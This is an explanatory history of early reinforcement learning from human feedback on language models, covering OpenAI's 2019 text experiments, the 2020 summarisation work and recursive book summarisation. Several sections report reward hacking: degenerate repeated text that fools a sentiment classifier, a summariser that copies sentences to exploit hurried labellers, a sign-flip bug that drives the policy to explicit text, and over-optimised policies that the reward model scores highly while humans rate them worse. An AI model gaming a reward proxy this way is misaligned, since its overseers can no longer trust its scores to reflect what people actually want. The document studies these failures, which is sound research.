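A pretrained language model writes fluent sentences before anyone gives it feedback. By 2019, researchers commonly trained such a model further on a particular task, which often worked much better than training a new one from scratch on that task's data. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Alec Radford's team at OpenAI had found that these models could perform some tasks reasonably well with no further training, and that an earlier one could learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones from very few labelled examples. Radford also co-wrote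 their 2019 paper on learning from preferences, which used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

This mattered for the reward model as well as the policy. If a network already represents the difference between a cheerful sentence and a gloomy one, the comparisons only have to show which one people prefer. In the 2018 DeepMind agenda, Leike and colleagues had suggested that an agent with broad experience might already have learned concepts close to what users intend, so teaching it a goal would take much less feedback.

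### Reinforcement learning inside language research

Meanwhile, researchers in translation and summarisation had started using reinforcement learning for a different reason. They usually trained a model to predict the next word of a human-written text, but judged its finished output with an automatic score. They scored translations with BLEU, which counts how many of the output's short word sequences also appear in a human translation, and summaries with ROUGE, which similarly measures overlap with a human-written summary.

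Reinforcement learning can train a model directly on such a score by treating it as a reward given when the text is complete. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues did this for translation and summarisation in 2015, and other groups followed. They then faced another form of the bleach problem. Leike and colleagues listed BLEU among the commonly used objectives that are poor substitutes for what people want and produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

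Some researchers therefore brought in human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues review this work:

- Khanh Nguyen and colleagues (2017) still used BLEU as the reward for translation, but distorted it with several models of human error to imitate the ratings that people would give. Their simulated judge therefore made mistakes, unlike the one in the Atari experiments.
- Julia Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) used real human evaluations of translations. They learned a reward "off-policy", meaning from translations that did not come from the system in training.
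- Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2017) trained a music generator on rewards taken from music theory, and added a KL penalty to keep it close to the model they had started from. In 2019 they applied related methods to dialogue, using implicit signs of what people liked.
- Florian Böhm and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and trained a summariser on it.

Böhm's team and Ziegler's team at OpenAI worked at the same time and arrived at the same basic design. Ziegler's team acknowledged that Böhm's had examined the learned reward and the resulting summaries of news articles more closely. Ziegler's team covered more tasks, used larger pretrained models and tested whether it helps to keep collecting comparisons during training.

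### Who carried the work forward

Paul Christiano is the only person who co-wrote all four OpenAI papers in this history. The table shows which of the 2017 paper's six authors also co-wrote the 2019 paper on the first text experiments, the 2020 summarisation paper and the 2022 instruction-following paper.

| Author in 2017 | Affiliation in 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
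| Jan Leike | DeepMind | No | No | Yes |
| Tom Brown | None listed | Yes | No | No |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | No | No | No |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | No | No | No |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |

Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, when Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amodei was at Google Brain. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, eventually ran its language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center, according to Daniel Filan's introduction of him on the podcast AXRP. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the same year, which explains his return to the author list in 2022. He joined Anthropic in 2024.

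Other researchers also worked on more than one of the papers. Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon, the joint first authors in 2019, both worked on the 2020 paper, and Jeffrey Wu co-wrote the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers. Irving worked on both Atari and language, co-writing the 2018 Atari paper on demonstrations, the debate proposal and the 2019 paper on text experiments. John Schulman, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, led the development of TRPO, used to train the simulated robots in 2017, and of proximal policy optimization (PPO), used to train the language models. He was also an author of the 2022 paper.

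### Did the method come from robotics?

A common account is that the method went straight from video clips to text. In *GPT-2 preference learning*, a page about training GPT-2 to write better poetry, Gwern Branwen traces his approach to the 2017 paper and explains that people can compare samples of text instead of video. OpenAI's papers partly support this account. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow Christiano and colleagues in asking labellers to choose between samples, and PPO also came from work on simulated robots and games.

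Other parts of the method, including the pretrained model and the KL penalty, came from language and sequence modelling. Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to Jaques and her colleagues. Some researchers also knew of work in both fields before 2019. Leike and colleagues had cited Kreutzer's translation experiment alongside the 2017 paper as an example of learning rewards from preferences.

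The technique is therefore better described as two lines converging. Kreutzer's and Böhm's experiments also make it likely that language researchers would have trained models on learned human judgements without OpenAI, at least for single tasks such as translation. The straight-line account better fits the people and their purpose, because Christiano, Amodei and Irving had wanted since 2018 to train systems that people supervise through conversation, and summarising news was useful to them mainly as practice for that.

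## What happened when the method was first applied to text in 2019?

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human comparisons for four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book either in a happy mood or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts. The style tasks worked well with 5,000 comparisons each. The summarisers, trained on 60,000, easily beat human-written summaries in the labellers' judgement, but they did so mostly by copying sentences from the text, which the researchers had not intended.

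### From video clips to passages of text

In the style tasks, the policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. The researchers had already trained this copy of GPT-2 further on books, so its text read like fiction from the start. In the summarisation tasks, the policy received up to 500 tokens of an article or post, followed by "TL;DR:", and wrote up to 75 tokens. Internet users put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a summary.

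Labellers picked the best of four samples instead of the better of two. Reading an article takes time, and showing more samples spreads that cost. A choice among four also conveys up to two bits of information instead of one. The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to this case. If r_0 to r_3 are the scores of the four samples, the probability that the labeller picks sample b is:

P(b is best) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_0) + exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3))

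With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the predicted chance that the labeller picks the first sample is 61%.

An earlier version of the project asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. As is usual with such ratings, they were inconsistent between labellers and over time. When most answers were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

The reward model was a second copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a number. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an independent reproduction of the project's code, explains that the model outputs a number at every token, but the code uses only the last one, which depends on the whole text. The language model therefore received one score for each finished text, whereas an Atari agent received a learned reward at each step.

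Ziegler and colleagues also tried using a single network as both policy and reward model, which would have saved computation. They could not make it work because the policy trained on far more data (two million texts) than the reward model, which had at most 60,000 labelled examples.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, worked in batches of 1,024 continuations or 512 summaries. The policy generated a batch, the reward model scored each text, and PPO raised the probability of the tokens in texts that scored better than expected. PPO limits how far one batch can change the policy.

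### The KL penalty

To stop the policy from seeking out strange text that the reward model overrates, Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty of Jaques and her colleagues. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the policy was trained on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3 and the deduction is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

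This reward has a known best policy:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

To see why, suppose one continuation has a higher penalised reward than another. Moving some probability to it raises the average reward, but also raises its penalty. The gain runs out when every continuation has the same penalised reward, and solving r − β log(π/ρ) = constant for π gives the formula. (Ziegler and colleagues print the exponent as βr, which uses β for the reciprocal.)

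Suppose the reference model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, their weights are 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.27. Dividing by the total gives the second continuation a probability of 23%. Both now have a penalised reward of 0.16, so a further shift would gain nothing. With β = 0.25, the second weight is 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46 and the probability rises to 86%. With no penalty, the best policy would always write the second continuation.

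The scale of the scores also matters in this formula, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The program therefore rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's texts had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Even with the same β, repeated runs sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference model. For the style tasks, the program therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% at a time, to reach a target divergence of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten nats over 24 tokens means that each token the policy writes is typically about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the reference model. For summaries, β stayed fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

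The researchers tested training without the penalty on a reward they knew exactly, the score of a classifier they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The policy answered different prompts with nearly the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. When the researchers replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour and had been used with the simulated robots, the text was more varied but still nonsensical.

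In the style tasks, the penalty also defined part of the goal. Labellers judged only the mood or the description, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues also used the classifier to measure how many comparisons the method needs. Instead of a labeller, a program picked the continuation that the classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. The researchers could also estimate the reward of the best possible policy at a given divergence. After two million continuations, their policies still earned much less than that, though longer training closed most of the gap.

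### Happy and descriptive writing

Human labellers then judged the style tasks. The table shows how often they preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected offline. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, and three labellers voted on each excerpt.

| Compared with | Happy mood | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
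| Model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected online | 50% | 48% |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons or collecting them during training made almost no difference. For the happy mood, 2,500 comparisons were enough, which fits the earlier finding by Radford's team on positive and negative reviews.

In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The reference model continued with polite requests and introductions, while the model trained on human choices made the constable stand up and smile at them. The model trained on the review classifier tended to write like a customer reviewing a product. In a tense scene between two characters, Gunnar and Ailia, it wrote "I love this. I love this whole room." Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices, perhaps because characters in a novel can be happy without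 saying they love things.

Hugging Face reproduced the style tasks with new code and got learning curves nearly identical to those from the original program. Some of the original data had been lost or corrupted, so both programs ran on similar replacement data. The match is good evidence that the published procedure works as described, but it does not cover the summarisation results, which caused more difficulty.

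### Summaries that copied the text

For summarisation, the main model started from plain GPT-2 and learned from 60,000 comparisons collected online. The researchers compared it with a supervised baseline fine-tuned on human-written summaries, a model trained both ways, and "lead-3", a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text. The table shows how often labellers preferred the main model, again with three votes on each of 1,024 texts.

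| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline trained further on 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Model trained on 60,000 comparisons collected offline | 64% | 65% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. For online versus offline data collection on Reddit posts, the introduction gives 71% instead of the table's 64%.

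The main model's summaries beat the human-written ones by a wide margin but lost to those produced by a rule that involves no learning. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, gave a different ranking, with the main model below the supervised baseline on both datasets and the model with both kinds of training above those two models.

The main model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries whole, and 98% of those in its news summaries. According to OpenAI's announcement, the figures for human-written summaries were only about 1% and 3%. The model that started from the supervised baseline copied much less than the main model, 6% and 30%. The network's design did not favour copying, unlike summarisers that other researchers had built with special copying mechanisms.

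The "smart" in the name refers to the main model's tendency to skip uninformative openings when it copied. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". For news articles, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the first three words included a colon, a sign of an uninformative opening. But plain GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the comparisons may have taught the model little more than to copy.

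Copying did make the summaries more truthful. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that contained only statements supported by the text.

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline trained further on comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
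| Main model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The main model's counts work out to 87% and 97%, although the paper's text gives 90% and 95%. The models that paraphrased often produced false statements by swapping names or combining sentences.

### Two explanations for the copying

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to mark down a summary for information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. Plain GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences, and these were accurate, so labellers chose them and training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers followed the instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

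This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, choosing lead-3 for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers disagreed, saying in the announcement that they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly. Checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so some labellers may have picked whichever summary copied the text.

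Both explanations can be true, and the second has better support for the news articles than for Reddit. Reddit's "human-written summaries" are whatever posters wrote under their own posts, and some are jokes. One of the paper's samples, for a long post about a musician, reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Even a careful labeller could prefer three copied sentences to that. The news summaries covered whole articles, but the researchers had cut the articles to 500 tokens, so a correct summary could mention something the labeller couldn't confirm.

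The win rates do not establish how well the model wrote, because the same pool of labellers provided the training comparisons and the final judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". It measures how well the model learned its labellers' preferences, so a model that exploits their shortcuts will also score well, much as the simulated gripper in 2017 won approval by only appearing to grasp an object.

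### How often labellers agreed

The labellers worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labellers and kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into the work of a larger group and removed the freelancers who answered them badly.

To measure the quality of the results, Ziegler and colleagues had two of the paper's authors answer 100 questions that five labellers had each answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same sample out of four.

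| Who is compared | Happy mood | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the table lists them as the agreement between two labellers. The table is more detailed, since it also gives margins of error (two points for pairs of labellers and five for the other human pairs).

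Even the authors, who knew what they wanted, disagreed on almost four questions in ten. A labeller often has to choose between a summary that leaves out an important point and one that contains a small error, and careful people weigh these faults differently. This makes careless labellers hard to detect, because careful ones disagree too.

Labellers agreed more with the authors than with each other on happy continuations, but the reverse was true on Reddit summaries. The Reddit result would be expected if many labellers followed a shared rule that the authors did not use, such as picking the summary that copies from the post. The margins of error are too wide for this to be more than a hint.

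Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of asking them to compare several summaries. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that the faults they found are real.

### Collecting comparisons during training

Following the 2017 experiments, the researchers built their system around online collection, in which labellers judged texts from the current policy during training, at a rate that was highest at the start. By the halfway point, the program required three quarters of the labels that had remained to be collected when policy training began, and it paused training if too few had arrived. It trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far.

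The benefit of online data collection was uncertain. It made no difference to style, perhaps because the original model's writing was already close enough to the goal. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model to the offline one about 65% of the time, and the researchers found that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. Online collection also raised the ROUGE score on news by three points, but the researchers caution in a footnote that this gap could be largely noise, since training runs vary considerably and repeating them with human labellers is expensive. Other results were also erratic. On Reddit, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

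Running label collection, reward model training and policy training together caused practical problems. A bug in one stopped the others, and the researchers could not easily test one part by itself. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model could already have learned from that person's answers, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. The test questions also became less useful as training went on, because they contained text from the original model, which labellers could increasingly tell apart from the new policy's output.

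Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for the limits of their summarisers, and thought online collection had made it worse. They had used the same hurried process even for their offline comparisons, because they had expected from the start to need online collection. They recommended collecting data in batches instead. Researchers would gather a large set of comparisons, train the reward model, train the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then gather a new set from the new policy. This would give them days instead of minutes to check labels. OpenAI used this approach in its next summarisation project.

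### The reversed reward

In one training run, a bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least. Reversing the whole penalised reward would normally produce nonsense, because the policy would also earn reward for moving away from natural language. However, the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals evidently cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the text fluent.

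For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its attitude was positive. Such text therefore had the lowest scores, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

The story later became a popular cautionary tale. A video script that the user Writer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes the incident to a single minus sign and omits the second reversal, which explains why the output was readable.

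Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. With it, a labeller who saw a stream of explicit text could have halted the run. The safeguard depends on people seeing the policy's output during training, which they do when labels are collected online but not when the policy trains against a fixed reward model.

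## How did the 2020 summarisation project get better results?

OpenAI's next summarisation project trained models to write summaries in their own words, and this time the researchers largely agreed with the labellers on which summaries were good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed six things from the 2019 project. They tested the individual effects of only two, model size and the separate value network, so their results do not show how much each of the other four contributed.

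| What changed | 2019 | 2020 | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | During training | In batches between training runs | No |
| Labellers | Freelancers screened with test questions | Contractors trained by the researchers | No |
| Starting point of the main model | Plain GPT-2 | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | No |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news | Filtered Reddit posts | No |
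| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | Yes |
| Value network (explained below) | Shared with the policy | Separate | Yes |

The 2020 dataset had 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 used to train each of the main 2019 summarisers. But each one conveyed less information, because labellers chose between two summaries instead of four.

The win rate against human-written Reddit summaries fell from 96% for the main 2019 model to about 70% for the best 2020 model. But the lower figure is better evidence of good writing, because the 2019 labellers had rewarded copying and some of the human-written summaries were jokes.

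### Reddit posts instead of news

Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts and kept news articles for testing. Copying a news article's first three sentences (the "lead-3" rule) was already a strong baseline. Labellers gave these copied summaries an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for human-written ones. The copied summaries were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a statistical adjustment for length.

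The researchers checked a sample of 143 of these judgements for labeller mistakes. In 20 cases, labellers had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. Of the 20 human-written summaries they had rated lower, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 included information that was not in it. This is probably because news sites wrote the summaries as highlights for readers who could see the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The 2019 labellers may therefore have had good reasons for some of their preference for copied news text.

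On Reddit, by contrast, copying rules now did poorly, although in 2019 labellers had preferred lead-3 to the poster's own summary for 97% of posts. Better labelling or better human-written summaries could explain the reversal. The researchers kept 123,169 of about three million posts, using only forums that a general reader could understand. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and removed those with a lot of profanity. Roughly two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

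### Batches of comparisons and closer work with labellers

As Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, the researchers collected comparisons in large batches and trained each new reward model on everything collected so far. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons, the second from about 42,000, the third from about 47,000 and the last from the full set. They chose which models to sample from as they went along, and thought a simpler, more systematic plan would probably work as well.

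In 2017, agents had learned badly when all the comparisons were collected at the start. Collecting comparisons in batches avoids part of that problem because later batches cover newer behaviour. The KL penalty also helps by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The larger effort went into choosing and training the labellers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions based on what they learned. New labellers then practised on shared examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

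Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and discuss disagreements. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

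On a subset of comparisons that the researchers had also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries instead of two, because guessing then gave 25% agreement rather than 50%. But in 2019 researchers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries far more often than they agreed with labellers, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared.

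Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the task was difficult. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one answer per comparison to cover more comparisons. Dropping the less confident answers made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the labellers who agreed least with others did not help.

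High agreement shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues considered this acceptable for summaries, but not for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do. For those tasks, they recommended that members of the affected groups help define good behaviour and work as labellers.

### The starting model and the value network

The researchers fine-tuned a model on the posters' own summaries, then used it as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The 2019 experiments had suggested that starting this way discourages copying, since the model that began with supervised fine-tuning copied far fewer sentences than the main model.

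PPO compares each summary's score with an estimate of that score, which a value network makes from the tokens written so far. In 2019 the value network shared its parameters with the policy, so training it could damage the policy's ability to write, especially early in training. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters and started it as a copy of the reward model. In a direct test, policies with a separate value network reached clearly higher rewards, though training them takes more memory.

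The rest of the training calculation was similar to the one used in 2019, with the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty and β = 0.05. The policy generated one million summaries during training.

### How good the summaries were

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. The difference between the two feedback-trained models suggests that size helps, although the policy, reward model and value network all grew together. Size is unlikely to explain the whole improvement since 2019, because the smaller 2020 model had less than twice as many parameters as the 2019 model.

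Length explains part of the result. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. The larger model's win rate then fell from 70% to 65%, and its advantage over the supervised model of the same size shrank by about a third.

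Labellers also gave 45% of the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries. The summaries improved most in coverage, which is how much of the important information they include. The model achieved this while copying less from the posts. About 46% of its word pairs appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model and 61% for a model with only pretraining.

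As in 2019, the project's labellers provided both the training comparisons and the final judgements. This is less of a concern than it was in 2019, because the labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on the main evaluation. However, the human summaries used for comparison were still weak, because Reddit posters write them casually, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

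The comparison with supervised learning was also uneven. The feedback models learned from thousands of hours of labelling, while the supervised models learned only from summaries found on Reddit. It would have been fairer to pay labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, but the researchers considered this too expensive. Reinforcement learning for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year.

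The models also worked on news articles, although the human feedback had covered only Reddit posts. The table shows labellers' average ratings out of 7. All the models have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
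| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

Training the model to imitate Reddit summaries made it slightly worse at summarising news than pretraining alone, while training it on human comparisons of Reddit summaries made it considerably better. This suggests that the comparisons taught it something about summarising in general. OpenAI's post also claims that, at equal length, the feedback model's summaries were rated higher than human-written ones, but this is less certain because the two sets hardly overlap in length.

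### What the reward model learned

The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy in predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add only about three points. A project that already has tens of thousands of comparisons would therefore gain little from a few thousand more of the same kind.

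The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single labeller. On summaries from the smaller supervised model, it agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, the same as an individual labeller, while a group of at least three labellers agreed with them 84% of the time. On news summaries, it matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, and labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time.

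The reward model could detect some detailed errors. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or apologised, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Other tests found odd weaknesses. It scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. The smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. This may come from the many relationship posts that do ask for advice.

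The reward model also favoured longer summaries. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model and the labellers both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, labellers preferred the edited version 76% of the time but the reward model only 66%. (The paper's main text gives 62.6% for the reward model, while its detailed table gives 66.0%.) Labellers' preference for longer summaries therefore does not fully explain the bias.

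ROUGE, the word-overlap score, was a much worse guide. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and about 50% of the time on the feedback model's, no better than chance. Summaries become harder for anyone to rank as the model improves. On the feedback model's summaries, the reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, to 62%, but labellers agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

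### Training too hard against the reward model

A reward model can predict which ordinary summaries people will prefer and still misjudge unusual ones. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before such errors mattered. They trained a series of policies against the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the third reward model, each with a different value of β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

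By the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model's scores also imply a win rate, which the researchers could set against the real one.

Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that labellers preferred more often. As optimisation continued, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the real one fell behind and then declined, until the reward model was anti-correlated with human judgement. According to OpenAI's blog post, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of those written by posters. Beyond that level the reward model had few good examples to learn from.

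With β at 0.10, one policy trained against this reward model ended with a divergence of 3.8 nats from the supervised model. Lowering β to 0.07 gave 9.4 nats, and lowering it to 0.05 gave 19. The most extreme policy, from which the paper prints samples, was at 250 nats. Over a summary of about 50 tokens, that is five nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model. At 19 nats, a typical token was about 1.5 times as probable.

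The extreme policy's summaries still contained the gist of each post, but in a strange and fixed style. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries about a broken fridge, an old password and a roommate's rent used many of the same misspelled phrases, and most ended with a rude demand for change and a plea for help. No labeller had asked for this style, but the reward model had never learned to give it a low score.

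Collecting comparisons in batches can correct such mistakes, but only after the training run. The last batch included about 8,300 comparisons between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats, so the final reward model was trained on text from policies optimised against the earlier one. The paper's curve covers only the earlier reward model, so it doesn't show how much further a policy could safely be optimised against the final one.

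ROUGE failed sooner. To compare it with the reward models, the researchers used a method that needs no reinforcement learning, called best-of-N. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence from the supervised model then has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking the supervised model's summaries by position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of a summary at position u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen summaries. Since log u averages −1/N for the best of N, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512.

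The researchers raised N, the number of candidate summaries, to as many as 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by any of the reward models. Any imperfect score can be over-optimised, but learning the score from human preferences delayed this. Best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward.

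### Summarising whole books

Anyone can check a summary of a Reddit post by reading the post, but the researchers eventually wanted to train models on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) moved towards that goal by summarising novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting tens of thousands of judgements of whole-book summaries was infeasible.

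A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and a model summarised each passage. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries and the model summarised the result, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then seven totalling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

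Labellers worked on one piece of the book at a time and did not need to have read the rest. They either wrote a summary of the piece or chose the better of two written by the model. At the higher levels, the text being summarised consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. Each task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. For context, the model also received summaries of the preceding text at the same level.

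The training followed the 2020 method, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A single model learned to summarise at every level. Labellers started with the opening passages of books and moved to higher levels once the summaries below were good enough to build on.

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary each, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, a score that OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. More than 15% received 5 out of 7. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

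The project also compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with imitation of summaries written by trained labellers, a test that had been too expensive in 2020. The same labellers wrote the demonstrations and compared summaries, and the researchers used this data to train 6-billion-parameter models to summarise opening passages. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitation of 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were more than three times as quick to collect, at about 1.8 minutes each against 6.5 for a demonstration. The poor quality of Reddit summaries therefore does not fully explain the advantage of human feedback, though that advantage appears only once the model has seen a fair number of good examples.

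### Why the book project mattered for safety

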